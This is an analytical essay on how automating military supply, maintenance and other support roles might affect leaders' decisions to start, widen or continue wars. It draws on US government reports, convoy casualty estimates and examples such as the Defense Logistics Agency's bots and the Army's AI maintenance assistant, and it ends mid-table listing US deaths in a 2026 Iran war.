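# How automating military logistics and support roles affects decisions to use force

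## Support forces and the costs that leaders weigh before using force

Support roles are military jobs other than fighting, such as supply, transport, maintenance, medical care, staff planning and intelligence analysis. Most people in uniform do these jobs. Armed forces have begun to automate parts of this work, using machines or programs for tasks that people did before, with or without a person checking the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, lists American uses that include forecasting when equipment will fail, sorting intelligence data, helping staffs plan and matching people to jobs.

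Some soldiers and scholars worry that automating support roles could lower the threshold for using force, which is how much must be at stake before leaders choose force. If a country needs fewer people to fight a war, or puts fewer of them in danger, its leaders may have less reason to hold back. Judging this worry requires knowing how big the support forces are and which of the costs that leaders weigh come from them.

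### What support forces do

An American armoured brigade combat team, the Army's standard formation of tanks and mechanised infantry, has about 4,040 soldiers. The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021) puts the total at about 16,330, including the units that support the brigade and its share of recruiting, training and administration. In a war zone, brigades like this one make up roughly a third of the Army's people. The rest belong to units that fly helicopters, build and clear roads, analyse intelligence, handle ammunition, repair vehicles and move supplies.

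Weapons themselves create much of the need for support. According to *The Other End of the Spear*, a US Army history of the subject (McGrath, 2007), the M1 tank needs three times as much fuel as its predecessor, and trucks have to carry that fuel forward. Support also takes combat troops away from fighting. In Iraq in 2005, two combat brigades did almost nothing except guard large bases and the people who ran them.

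Whether a unit counts as combat or support depends on the mission. Army aircraft usually support ground troops, but according to CBO, plans for the 1999 Kosovo deployment called for ground troops to support the aircraft by defending their bases in Albania. CBO also acknowledges, in the notes to a 2025 force-planning tool, that some of the brigades it classifies as support could be considered combat units in another context.

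### The tooth-to-tail ratio

The tooth-to-tail ratio compares the number of combat troops (the tooth) with the number of people who support them (the tail). McGrath calculated it for the US Army's large deployments since 1917 by sorting the listed units in each theatre by function. He counted support people within combat units, such as an infantry battalion's headquarters clerks and mechanics, as part of the tail. In the American force in France in November 1918, 65 percent of the troops belonged to combat units, but only 53 percent were combat troops by his count.

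| Deployment | Who is in the count | Combat share |
|---|---|---|
| France, November 1918 | Army expeditionary force | 53% |
| Western Europe, April 1945 | Army theatre force | 39% |
| Korea, July 1953 | Army, with its base in Japan | 33% |
| Vietnam, 1968 | Army in South Vietnam | 33% or 35% (McGrath gives both) |
| West Germany, 1974 | Army in Germany | 27% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Army theatre force | about 30% |
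| Iraq, January 2005 | soldiers in Iraq | 40% |
| Iraq, January 2005 | the same, plus 58,000 contractors | 28% |
| Iraq, January 2005 | the same, plus about 30,000 troops in Kuwait | 25% |

The combat share of the force fell most between the world wars, when the Army replaced horses and marching with engines. After that it stays between a quarter and two-fifths, and how far it has declined since 1945 depends heavily on the last three rows, which describe one deployment in one month. If only soldiers inside Iraq are counted, the combat share is similar to that of the force that defeated Germany. If the contractors who cooked, drove and repaired are also counted, along with the supply base across the border, the force has the largest support share in the series. McGrath also warns of a hidden tail, because commanders often pull infantrymen out of their companies for other jobs while the paperwork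 still lists them as infantry.

No current official figure gives the Army's tooth-to-tail ratio, the ratio of combat to support troops. The *Defense Manpower Profile Report* (2026), from the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense), lists a planned 454,000 active soldiers for fiscal year 2026. It places 305,906 of them in "forces" and 148,094, or 33 percent, in "infrastructure", mostly schools, hospitals and administration. This agrees with the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which puts about two-thirds of the regular Army in units ready to deploy. But "forces" includes both truck companies and tank companies, so the figure doesn't separate support troops from combat troops. The same tables show that central logistics, the national system of depots and supply, employs 966 active soldiers and 28,987 civilians, so robots in those depots would mostly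 replace civilians who would not have gone to war.

Hooker (2026), in *The State of the US Army*, counts 31 active manoeuvre brigades (armoured, Stryker and light infantry). At CBO's 4,000 to 4,700 soldiers each, they hold roughly 27 to 32 percent of the active Army. McGrath estimates that only 43 to 52 percent of the soldiers in such brigades, as designed in 2004, are combat troops. Counting by occupation gives a share similar to the brigade figure. In CNA's *Table B-20. Active Component Enlisted Members, FY19*, 101,071 of 387,075 enlisted soldiers, or 26 percent, have jobs in infantry, gun crews and the like. Most of the Army is therefore support under each of these definitions, but a claim such as "AI will cut the tail by a tenth" means little without knowing whether the tail includes contractors, depot civilians and instructors.

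### What a leader weighs

Deaths among a country's own forces get more attention in public debate than any other loss from using force. Support troops die in wars too, so automating their work could in principle reduce those deaths.

Support accounts for most of the financial cost of maintaining a force. The armoured brigade costs about $690 million a year to run by itself and $3.16 billion with its support and overhead, in 2021 dollars. These CBO figures exclude new weapons and the operations themselves.

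Leaders also weigh how long it takes to deploy a force. The Army took just under 180 days to build up more than 300,000 troops for the Gulf War of 1991. A long buildup gives the adversary time to prepare, allies time to reconsider, and opponents at home time to speak out.

A war also ties up soldiers who may be needed elsewhere. Hooker argues that the active Army could not meet the demands of two major campaigns at once, even with substantial help from the reserves, so every brigade sent to one place weakens the threat to use force somewhere else. The Army Reserve consists mostly of support units, according to *U.S. Military Forces in FY 2021*, a survey by the Washington research institute CSIS. A big deployment therefore takes part-time soldiers away from civilian jobs, and their families and employers notice, including in towns with no military base.

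Leaders also depend on legislatures for money and on voters for office, and in the United States, Congress sets the maximum size of the armed forces. The political cost of using force is the public support, votes and legislative allies that leaders lose at home. Deaths, taxes and call-ups all add to this cost, but none of them reduces a leader's votes at a fixed rate.

The last cost is the adversary's response. An enemy may retaliate, bring in allies or hold out for years, and leaders have to guess which. Unlike the other costs, this one depends on the enemy's choices, so formal theories of war treat both sides' costs together.

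Automating support roles can reduce casualties while making a war more expensive. A driverless supply truck may save a driver's life but cost more than the truck it replaced. For a leader who fears casualties more than deficits, this makes the war less politically damaging despite the added expense.

### Starting, widening and continuing

"Using force" covers three decisions, and the costs bear on them differently.

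A leader deciding whether to start a war or launch a strike faces the build-up time, the request for consent and uncertainty about how the enemy will reply. Widening the use of force means adding targets, territory, weapons or opponents to a fight already under way. Much of the support is then in place, and the limit is often the fuel, munitions, repaired aircraft and finished plans it can deliver. When a leader decides whether to continue or stop, deaths have accumulated, equipment has worn out and units need relief.

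Support forces matter most to the decision to continue a war. In Vietnam and Iraq the Army built large camps with their own permanent staffs, and McGrath observes that these stayed in place while the fighting units rotated through. An occupation in its third year needs all of this support, whereas a raid needs little. Automating support could therefore plausibly make a war easier to prolong while barely affecting the decision to start it, because a shortage of mechanics and drivers would be less of a reason to end the war. Evidence about one decision also does not carry over to the others. For example, whether voters approve of an airstrike is a poor guide to whether they will tolerate a long campaign.

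### The claim as a chain

Put in order, the worry runs like this:

1. AI and robots do support work that people did before.
2. The armed forces then need fewer people, or expose fewer to danger.
3. The costs that leaders weigh fall as a result.
4. Leaders use force more readily: they start, widen or continue it over smaller stakes.

Any step between automating support work and changing a decision to use force can fail, even if the others hold. For example, a sergeant may ignore the software's maintenance forecast, or a staff may rewrite its plan from scratch, and the software then has no further effect. American strategy documents describe AI as supporting personnel rather than replacing them.

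Automating support work may not make the force any smaller. The Congressional Research Service found no Pentagon statement that it intends to reduce the total size of the armed forces through AI. It expects local adjustments, with saved time going into training or operations and new jobs appearing in data management and cyber defence. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI-related investments. The same request would add roughly 44,500 troops, according to Militarnyi's *Pentagon Plans to Expand US Armed Forces by About 44,500 Troops*, though Task & Purpose notes that Congress has yet to approve the numbers. Earlier technology did not reliably shrink staffs either. Headquarters grew from 8 percent of the force in 1918 to 38 percent in Germany in 1974, even though better communications should have let smaller headquarters run an army. The share in Iraq was down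 to 18 percent by 2005, after Congress had pressed the Army to move people from support to combat roles. McGrath credits reorganisation for the fall, which suggests that technology shrinks a staff only when someone decides to cut it. Hooker writes that the Army staff grew by 60 percent after the attacks of September 2001.

The number of people a force needs and the number it exposes to danger can also change separately. CBO gives figures for two kinds of Air Force squadron, both scaled to 12 aircraft. A squadron of F-16 fighters has 420 people of its own and 1,260 when support and overhead are included. A squadron of MQ-9 Reapers, drones whose pilots sit on the ground, has 380 and 1,020. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft removes that pilot from danger but leaves most of the headcount unchanged. Conversely, a program that replaces forty analysts at a base in Virginia cuts the headcount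 without removing anyone from danger.

Even a smaller or safer support force may not lower the costs that leaders weigh before using force. CBO cautions that cutting a combat unit saves the money spent on its support only if the department also disbands the support units. Similarly, when software frees people from support work, the department keeps paying them until it cuts their posts.

The last link is between lower costs and leaders' decisions. Leaders may behave as before when costs fall, because the law, an ally's refusal or fear of retaliation was already holding them back. Having a force that is less costly to use may even lead to less fighting, because the threat of using it may be enough. This is the hardest of the four links to observe, since it requires knowing what a leader would have done if the same war had cost more.

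### Kant's version

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a lasting peace requires republican constitutions, under which going to war needs the citizens' consent. He reasoned that citizens would hesitate because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it out of their own property, repair the devastation and carry the debt afterwards. A monarch who owns the state gives up no banquets or hunts by going to war and can decide on one for trivial reasons.

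In Kant's account, citizens hesitate to go to war because they both make the decision and bear the costs. Automating support roles leaves the decision with citizens but could reduce the costs they bear, so a country could keep its constitution and elections and still lose some of that hesitation. Kant knew that a state can weaken the link between deciding on war and bearing its costs without changing its constitution, and *Perpetual Peace* opposes borrowing for foreign conflicts because easy credit makes war easy.

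Kant's argument applies less strongly to support work. Automating supply and maintenance lightens only one of his four burdens, the fighting, and only for soldiers behind the front. Citizens still have to pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt. In countries with volunteer armies, most citizens already consent to wars that other people will fight, so automating support roles may make little further difference. Kant also thought that standing armies could become so expensive in peacetime that rulers started wars to be rid of the burden, and cheaper support forces would weaken that motive.

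### Automating support and automating weapons

Most modern versions of the claim, including those from writers on AI risk, concern weapons. Bradley Craycraft, an Army major, gives one in Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026). He starts from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that war draws together the government, the military and the people. Craycraft argues that rulers who needed mass armies had to give ordinary people rights and a say in return for their service, and that the public's stake in war then discouraged reckless wars. He argues that autonomous weapons end this bargain, and "the threshold for violence plummets". His argument is historical and includes no data on how governments have actually decided. He also grants that the volunteer force and long-distance strikes had already weakened the link.

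Even if autonomous weapons make leaders more willing to use force, it would be a mistake to assume that automating logistics and support has the same effect. Autonomous weapons replace the people who go nearest the enemy, so a government with enough of them may be able to fight without sending anyone. Automated supply systems do not replace the infantry, so a leader still has to send soldiers, explain why, and answer for those who die, though perhaps fewer drivers and mechanics will be among the dead.

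Automating support roles also has effects that the argument from casualties misses. Faster planning leaves a government fewer months in which to change its mind. More reliable maintenance lets more aircraft fly each day. Intelligence analysis is the support job closest to combat, because it can produce lists of targets. Automating it can multiply the strikes available to a commander without taking any soldiers out of danger.

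## What AI automates in supply and maintenance, and whether fewer people are needed

Supply and maintenance are good areas for testing whether AI takes over support work and whether the armed forces then need fewer people, the first two steps of that chain. Both kinds of work leave detailed records, and American agencies have published some figures on what the software does and how many hours it saves.

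### The Defense Logistics Agency's agents

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supplies the American armed forces with fuel, food, spare parts and medical goods. Its chief information officer says in Konkel's *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (2026) that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were running autonomously by September 2026. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task of several steps without a person directing each one.

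Many of these agents are probably older and simpler than the name suggests. *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025) counted nearly 200 automations ten months earlier and called them robotic process automation, which is software that follows fixed rules to do repetitive clerical work. The agency already had 82 such bots in 2020 (FedScoop, *For the Defense Logistics Agency, it's all about the RPAs*). It may have added language models to some of them since, but the matching count suggests that many of the 2026 agents are the 2025 automations under a new name.

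*Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes the bots used at one DLA branch, Weapons Support. They take in records from the branch's purchasing and supply systems. Depending on its job, a bot sends a query to the right office, notifies a supplier, retrieves proof of delivery, writes a report or tidies the contract file after an award. Branch employees build the bots after training in software development. They interview the staff who do a task, map each step and the policy behind it, and sometimes fix the process before automating it. Then they test the bot under a wide range of conditions and keep the test plans for later audits.

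People therefore check a bot mainly before it starts work, and afterwards handle the cases it can't finish. DLA processes about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025), and the system "kicks out" the problem orders for a person to fix. Adarryl Roberts, DLA's chief information officer, said the next step was to keep orders moving without a person having to fix them.

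GovCIO's *AI's Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics* reports that other virtual agents now let military customers get answers without talking to anyone. Roberts wants to simplify help-desk work. He said that when a unit calls to ask where its package is, staff may have to search 24 or 25 systems.

When more is at stake, DLA officials describe AI agents that would alert staff, who would make the decisions. Goulait (2026), in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*, interviewed the heads of a centre that opened in July 2026 to spread AI through the agency. Its director, Major General Stephanie Howard, imagines agents that run in the background and flag what staff should look at. In her deputy's example, software would show which suppliers and warehouses are near a wildfire, and staff would decide whether to move the stock.

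The savings are small for an agency with thousands of employees. Molinaro reports an estimated 300,000 work hours saved a year. At 2,080 hours for a full-time year, that is the work of about 144 people, or roughly three-quarters of a person per bot. Roberts has said that bots can do the work of more than a dozen employees (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). That may be true of the busiest bots, but it can't be the average. At Weapons Support, 20 uses of automation saved about 18,000 hours, the work of eight or nine people. Savings per bot also seem to be falling. The 82 bots of 2020 had saved more than 200,000 hours within about a year. The number of bots has since more than doubled, while the yearly saving has grown by about half. Neither Molinaro nor Skelton subtracts the hours that employees spend building and maintaining the bots.

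### Predicting when equipment will fail

Mechanics have traditionally repaired machines after they broke or replaced parts on a fixed schedule. A machine can break down when it is needed most, and mechanics who follow a schedule replace parts that would have lasted months longer. Predictive maintenance uses data from the machine to time repairs. Sensors record measurements such as vibration or temperature, and software warns mechanics when it finds patterns that tend to come before a failure, so that they can remove the part early.

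Military Times' *US Army turns to predictive maintenance to cut mishaps* (2023) describes several cases involving Army helicopters. Abnormal vibration in the tail rotor of a UH-60 Black Hawk pointed to a failing gearbox. Mechanics took the gearbox apart and found it was within hours of a failure that would probably have destroyed the aircraft. Sensor data also led the Army to pull an AH-64 Apache from service just before a gearbox in its nose failed.

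These cases show that prediction can save aircraft and crews, but not that it saves labour. A more sensitive warning setting detects more failures but also causes mechanics to remove more healthy parts, and a list of successful predictions leaves out those false alarms.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found little evidence of how well predictive maintenance works in the military. The Pentagon spends about $90 billion a year maintaining its weapon systems and issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services had started pilot programmes but still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. They also generally had no way to measure whether the forecasts helped, and service officials acknowledged that their success stories came from limited experience.

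GAO made 16 recommendations, and the services had carried out nine of them by January 2026. Most of those nine concern organisation. Every service has put an office in charge, and all but the Marine Corps have written a plan. Six of the seven still open concern measuring and reporting results. Only the Navy has finished that part, and it now tracks maintenance hours per flight hour, the kind of measure that would show whether fewer mechanics can keep the same aircraft flying. The Army said it might have its measures in 2027.

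When prediction has saved mechanics hours, they have generally stayed and done other repairs. According to GAO, temporary exemptions from policy allow units to spend the saved hours on maintenance backlogs in other systems. Those backlogs are large. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) cites GAO's Diana Maurer, who says long maintenance delays, missing parts and too few trained repair staff have reduced the share of ships, vehicles and aircraft fit for their missions. Software can't help much with the missing parts. If it predicts a failure a month ahead but the replacement part takes six months to arrive, the aircraft will still be grounded.

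### AIAM, the Army's repair assistant

Soldiers who repair equipment have long worked from thick paper manuals. The Army's Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance tool (AIAM) puts the manuals in a web application for phones, tablets and laptops. A soldier describes the problem, and the program pulls up the relevant passages and guides the soldier through the repair. It can also run the routine inspections that take up many Monday mornings in the motor pool, listing each item due and producing an editable version of the Army's inspection form. Supervisors then vet the reported faults and decide what level of repair each one needs. Supply clerks can use the same application to check stocks and gather requests for parts.

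Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*, reports that the first version of the program, AIAM, often gave made-up answers. Its developers had only combined a manual with an AI model and asked it questions. After several attempts, they had the AI navigate the digitised manual and take its answers from the text, which reduced the problem. By October 2026 the Army had loaded 200 to 250 manuals out of thousands, and about 4,000 users had sent feedback. AIAM does not yet predict failures, though the officer Lawrence interviewed said that was the vision for it.

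People still check the material at several points. For example, a person reviews the result when a new manual is added. The Army article *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers* (Chmielewski, 2026) credits this review with keeping the tool "100 percent accurate", but it also reports that AIAM is turning up errors that have been in Army manuals for decades. A tool that quotes a manual faithfully will repeat the manual's mistakes, so the accuracy claim can't be literally true.

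AIAM is also the first stage of a three-stage support system. If the software can't solve a problem, the soldier's request goes to a logistics assistance representative, a civilian expert who tries to help by video or chat. An expert travels to the unit only if that fails. This is the most direct way the software could reduce the number of people deployed. The Army might employ as many experts as before but send fewer of them to a war zone.

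That saving depends on a working connection, which an enemy will try to cut. According to Mahoney, Roberts raised the same problem about DLA's systems. The AIAM team is also building an option for soldiers in combat, called Battleshort, that skips the AI and sends their requests straight to a human expert. Those soldiers may not have time to work through the software's questions.

Nicholaus Saacks, an Army official, says in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026) that AIAM is meant to lift administrative burdens from soldiers "so they have more time to do the warfighting". Neither AIAM nor DLA's bots take anyone out of a convoy, though robots that carry supplies under fire might.

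### Whether posts disappear

The Congressional Research Service found no Pentagon plan to shrink the armed forces through AI, but it thinks some headquarters, logistics and support organisations could operate with fewer people. New work may cancel out those reductions, because the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI and autonomous weapons may require dedicated staff to test each system before use and monitor it afterwards.

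Private companies want people with the same skills, so the Pentagon may hire contractors for some of the new work. Military headcount could then fall while contractor numbers rise, and Congress has no good way to see the net result yet. The Congressional Research Service suggests that members ask how the Pentagon measures AI's effect on the number of people it needs.

Sean De Lorenzo, deputy director of DLA's new centre, told Goulait that AI is never meant to replace staff, and Roberts has said much the same. These assurances are weak evidence, because the agency needs its employees to describe their own work so that others can automate it, and Howard calls employees' fear her biggest obstacle. It is more informative that Roberts, according to GovCIO, presents AI as a way to get the agency's work done despite a lack of resources. If he is right, the shortage came first and the software covers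 part of the gap, so a smaller staff at DLA in a few years would not by itself prove that AI had made people unnecessary.

### How much of an officer's work AI could do

*AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), estimates what share of the daily workload in each of 131 Army officer specialties today's AI tools could heavily affect. It bases the estimates on the closest civilian occupations in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks jobs down into work activities.

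| Officer specialty | Share of workload exposed to AI |
|---|---|
| Family medicine physician | 64% |
| Operations research analyst | about 55% |
| Lawyer | about 50% |
| Intelligence officer | about 47% |
| Logistician | about 45% |
| Field artillery officer | 33% |
| Infantry officer | 25% |

Support officers are more exposed to AI than combat officers, which fits the idea that automation will cut support roles before combat roles. But if AI speeds up 45 percent of a logistician's work, the Army still needs someone for the other 55 percent, and it could remove posts only by combining the remaining work from several jobs. SCSP itself argues that the Army should use every saved hour for training and warfighting.

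The method also leaves out enlisted soldiers, who make up most of the force and do most of the driving, repairing and loading. A civilian database describes the work of an office-based logistics officer fairly well, but it contains little about the work the same officer does in a field camp under rocket attack.

SCSP estimates that AI could do more of a combat officer's work in war than in peace. For infantry officers the share rises from 25 percent in peace to 33 percent in war, and for artillery officers from 33 to 40 percent. SCSP's explanation is that officers in battle spend more effort gathering information and identifying objects, and that many of their tasks become simpler. The comparison relies on a survey of officers recruited through LinkedIn. Eleven infantry and five artillery officers answered about peacetime, and eight infantry and two artillery officers answered about war.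 SCSP calls its results a hypothesis, and the wartime figures should be treated as no more than that.

### Cheaper prediction and the demand for judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, give a general reason to doubt that AI will shrink armed forces. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction uses available data to fill in missing information, such as which gearbox will fail next. Judgment sets the value of the possible outcomes, as when a commander weighs the risk of flying a helicopter with a doubtful gearbox against the need for that helicopter tomorrow.

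Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this increases demand for good data and judgment, which are needed to make and use predictions. If an army can make a thousand times as many predictions, someone must decide far more often what to do about them. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) repeats the argument and concludes that AI makes people more important in war.

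They allow an exception that covers much of the work in this section. Sometimes a person can state in advance what to do in every case, and a machine can then apply that one judgment to thousands of decisions on its own. So the prospects for automating a task depend on how much data there is and on whether anyone can settle the judgment beforehand.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
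| **Judgment easy to define** | Machines can take over (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (errors in targeting) |
| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

DLA's bots do the kinds of tasks this scheme predicts will be automated. Marcus Miller, who builds them at Weapons Support, told Skelton that a task can be automated only if people already follow a well-defined process consistently. Roberts prefers deterministic models, which give the same output for the same input, for a similar reason. The new human work that Goldfarb and Lindsay expect has appeared too; people now build bots, review work manually and stay on call as experts. Automation created such work long before machine learning. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who recalled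 in the 1980s that the military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software.

Newer agents challenge the argument more because they act as well as predict, and they can work through tasks for which nobody has written out every rule. Lawrence's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made of agents, including network analysts and analytic support. Under the scheme above, people should still be working alongside the machines on this kind of analysis, because it has plenty of data but calls for difficult judgment. A planned team is weak evidence, but if it works, some tasks that needed a person in 2020 no longer do.

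People still decide which networks matter and what risks to run in defending them, but a handful of officers might make those choices for many teams of agents. Goldfarb and Lindsay's principle implies that human judgment becomes more valuable, and that can be true even if far fewer people are needed to exercise it.

An organisation may also cut staff whose judgment it still needs. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts. The department is a civilian agency under its own budget pressures, so this is only a warning about what could happen in military supply.

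Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work in logistics because peacetime bureaucracy supplies orderly records and stable rules. Fighting disrupts both. Units use up parts at rates that the records don't predict, networks fail, and commanders change priorities by the hour. This view conflicts with SCSP's estimate that AI can do more in wartime, because SCSP looks at which tasks suit AI, while Goldfarb and Lindsay look at whether the data will be available during fighting. Battleshort, which bypasses the AI in combat, is a small piece of evidence for Goldfarb and Lindsay. If they are right, a support force that looks oversized in peacetime could be short of people in a war, and a government that had cut it would find this out after deciding to fight.

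### Cutting posts, moving people and doing more

When software saves staff time, an armed force can cut jobs, move people into combat units, or get more done with the same staff. These choices affect decisions to use force in different ways.

Cutting jobs saves money, but cutting those of civilian clerks and depot workers does little to make a war less unpopular. Cutting jobs in Army Reserve supply units would matter more, because a government could then fight a war while calling up fewer people from civilian life.

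Moving people from support to combat units gives leaders more units to send, but the gain is limited because each new unit needs support of its own. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, each armoured brigade of about 4,040 soldiers has about 12,290 people behind it in support and overhead. If AI let the Army do without a tenth of those people, ten such brigades would release about 12,290 posts, fewer than the 15,100 or so needed for one more brigade with its support reduced in the same way. The transfer would help a leader who lacks the troops for a second campaign, but not one who holds back for fear of casualties, because it would put more people in danger.

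Most of the evidence so far suggests that AI lets the same people do more work. Mechanics spend the saved hours on other repairs, and DLA's staff move from data entry to harder problems. This has little effect on a leader's first decision to fight, because the same number of people deploy and face risk. It matters more for widening or prolonging a war, which depends on the flow of parts and repaired aircraft. It also draws little attention at home, since troop numbers don't change and Congress has no cut or increase to debate. However, some of the extra output will only restore readiness already lost to shortages of parts and mechanics.

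## Deaths in support roles and which of them machines could prevent

Automating support work can reduce casualties in a war only if it removes a danger that support troops face, and those dangers vary considerably from war to war. In Iraq and Afghanistan, much of the danger was on supply roads. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, support troops died at bases and in aircraft, from drones, missiles, accidents and illness.

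### Fuel and water convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan

The Army Environmental Policy Institute wanted to know how many casualties the Army would avoid by using less fuel and bottled water. To find out, *Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009) used Army records of casualties in supply convoys. Casualties here include soldiers, contractors and other civilians who were killed or wounded.

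| Fiscal year | Iraq | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 531 | 5 |
| 2004 | 994 | 11 |
| 2005 | 618 | 33 |
| 2006 | 452 | 64 |
| 2007 | 263 | 75 |

Resupply missions in Iraq and Afghanistan led to 3,046 casualties over five years, about 10 to 12 percent of all Army casualties in the two wars. The published totals do not separate the dead from the wounded. Over the whole Iraq war, hostile action killed about 3,500 American service members and wounded about 32,000, roughly one death in every ten casualties. If the same proportion held on the supply roads, about 300 of the 3,046 died.

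The Army kept no count of its convoys, so Eady and colleagues estimated the risk per trip. For Iraq in 2007, they divided the fuel moved that year, about 502 million gallons, by the 97,818 gallons that a typical 16-truck convoy could carry, which gives 5,133 convoys. They assigned half of the year's 263 resupply casualties to fuel, because fuel made up about half of what convoys carried by volume. The result is 132 casualties, or one for every 39 fuel convoys. In Afghanistan, 38 casualties in an estimated 897 fuel convoys make one for every 24. The estimated risk was somewhat lower for water convoys, at one casualty per 62 convoys in Iraq and one per 29 in Afghanistan.

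These rates are less precise than they look, partly because the method assumes that every truck travelled full. If many were half empty, the Army ran more convoys and each was less dangerous than estimated. The split between fuel and water is also doubtful. The gallons used to estimate the number of convoys imply that Iraq received more than four times as much fuel as drinking water, yet the casualties are divided 50 to 20.

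*Army Sees Smart Energy as Mission Critical* (2013) reports different figures from Katherine Hammack, then an assistant secretary of the Army. She said in April 2013 that one in 46 convoys in Afghanistan suffered a casualty and that about 20 percent of casualties there happened during resupply. Her convoy figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier one because she counted convoys in which somebody was hurt, and a single bomb can hurt several people. Her 20 percent is well above the Army-wide share of 10 to 12 percent, but it covers only Afghanistan, where resupply casualties were rising through 2007 while those in Iraq fell.

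### What driverless trucks could have saved

The same Army study describes a typical convoy, which makes it possible to estimate how driverless trucks would have affected casualties. Sixteen fuel trucks, each with a gunman aboard, travel with four gun trucks that carry four soldiers each. Assuming one driver per fuel truck, the convoy has 48 people, with 32 in the fuel trucks and 16 in the gun trucks. If everyone in the convoy faces the same risk and the Army runs as many convoys as before, expected casualties fall in proportion to the number of people taken off the road.

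| Fuel convoys, 2007 | Iraq | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated convoys | 5,133 | 897 |
| Estimated casualties | 132 | 38 |
| Half the fuel trucks driverless, gunmen still aboard | 110 | 32 |
| Half the fuel trucks with nobody aboard | 88 | 25 |
| All the fuel trucks with nobody aboard | 44 | 13 |

Removing the crews from every fuel truck would have avoided about 113 casualties in the two countries that year, perhaps a dozen of them deaths. That is only about 3 or 4 percent of Army casualties, because fuel accounts for half of resupply casualties and escorts would still suffer a third of the casualties from fuel resupply.

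The assumption of equal risk probably overstates how many deaths driverless trucks would prevent. Someone who plants bombs to kill soldiers would have reason to let the driverless trucks pass and wait for the crewed gun trucks. The driverless trucks also break down, and soldiers would have to stop on a dangerous road to recover them or destroy the load.

The assumption that the number of convoys stays the same matters more for decisions about force. If half the trucks had no one aboard and the Army responded by running 50 percent more convoys, casualties in Iraq would be back at 132, but the Army would be delivering 50 percent more fuel. A government could use the extra fuel to support a larger or longer campaign.

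Automating supply trucks would at first mostly protect contractors, whose deaths get less public attention than soldiers' deaths. Long highway runs are the easiest to automate, and in the study's model supply route, contractors drive every truck on the 225-mile leg from Kuwait into Iraq. They share the next two legs with soldiers, and only soldiers drive the last 25 miles.

Cutting the demand for fuel would protect the escorts too, since fewer convoys would need them. Eady and colleagues estimate that if 20 brigades used 20 percent less fuel, the Army would avoid 70 casualties over five years. Replacing the leg from Kuwait with a pipeline would avoid about nine a year. At the time, the Army was partly doing the opposite by replacing Humvees with heavily armoured vehicles, which protected their passengers much better against bombs but burned more fuel and so needed more convoys. Even so, resupply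 casualties in Iraq fell by nearly three-quarters between 2004 and 2007, without driverless trucks.

### Supply robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army uses uncrewed vehicles for supply on a large scale, but they are low tracked or wheeled robots rather than driverless fuel trucks. Units send them over the last few kilometres with ammunition, water, food and batteries, because small drones watch the roads behind the front and attack trucks and pickups. Some also bring wounded soldiers back.

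Operators in shelters steer most of these machines by video over a radio or satellite link. Other soldiers load the robot, scout its route with a drone, unload it at the far end and repair it if it returns. Many don't return, because drones, mines, mud and jamming stop them. The crew is mostly under cover and some distance from the road, so the robots can save the drivers and stretcher-bearers who would otherwise make the trip. They do much less to protect the infantry at the far end or the operators, whom the enemy also hunts with drones.

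The robots avoid the escort problem in the American example because a unit can accept losing one and so sends them without guards. However, they carry much less. A Stryker brigade, the Army formation in Eady and colleagues' model, burns 6,850 gallons of fuel a day, which weighs about 20 tonnes. A robot carrying 300 kilograms would need about 70 trips a day to deliver it. Such machines suit infantry who hold a static line and need few supplies, but their use there is a poor guide to supplying an armoured advance.

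Ukraine's use of robots is evidence about how long an army can keep fighting, but not about whether a government with such machines is more willing to start a war, because Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion. Soldiers may be able to hold a position that no truck can reach if a robot can bring water and ammunition. They may also be kept there longer, because delivering supplies by robot is easier than sending fresh troops on foot to replace tired ones.

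### American deaths in the Iran war

The American toll in the Iran war had reached 23 by the end of October 2026, and Stassis (2026), in *Amid Iran conflict, ‘non-hostile’ deaths of 2 US airmen raise overseas toll*, gives the same number on 4 November. The Pentagon attributes 11 of the deaths to enemy action and 12 to other causes, according to Frank (2026), in *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*. Sorted by the work people did, the deaths look like this:

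| Deaths | Work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Staff of a logistics headquarters | Drone strike, Kuwait, 1 March |
| 1 | Supply specialist in a space unit | Attack on an air base, Saudi Arabia, 1 March |
| 1 | Signals officer in a division headquarters | Sudden illness, Kuwait, 6 March |
| 6 | Crew of a refuelling tanker | Crash, Iraq, 12 March |
| 1 | Navy helicopter pilot | Crash, Arabian Sea, 1 July |
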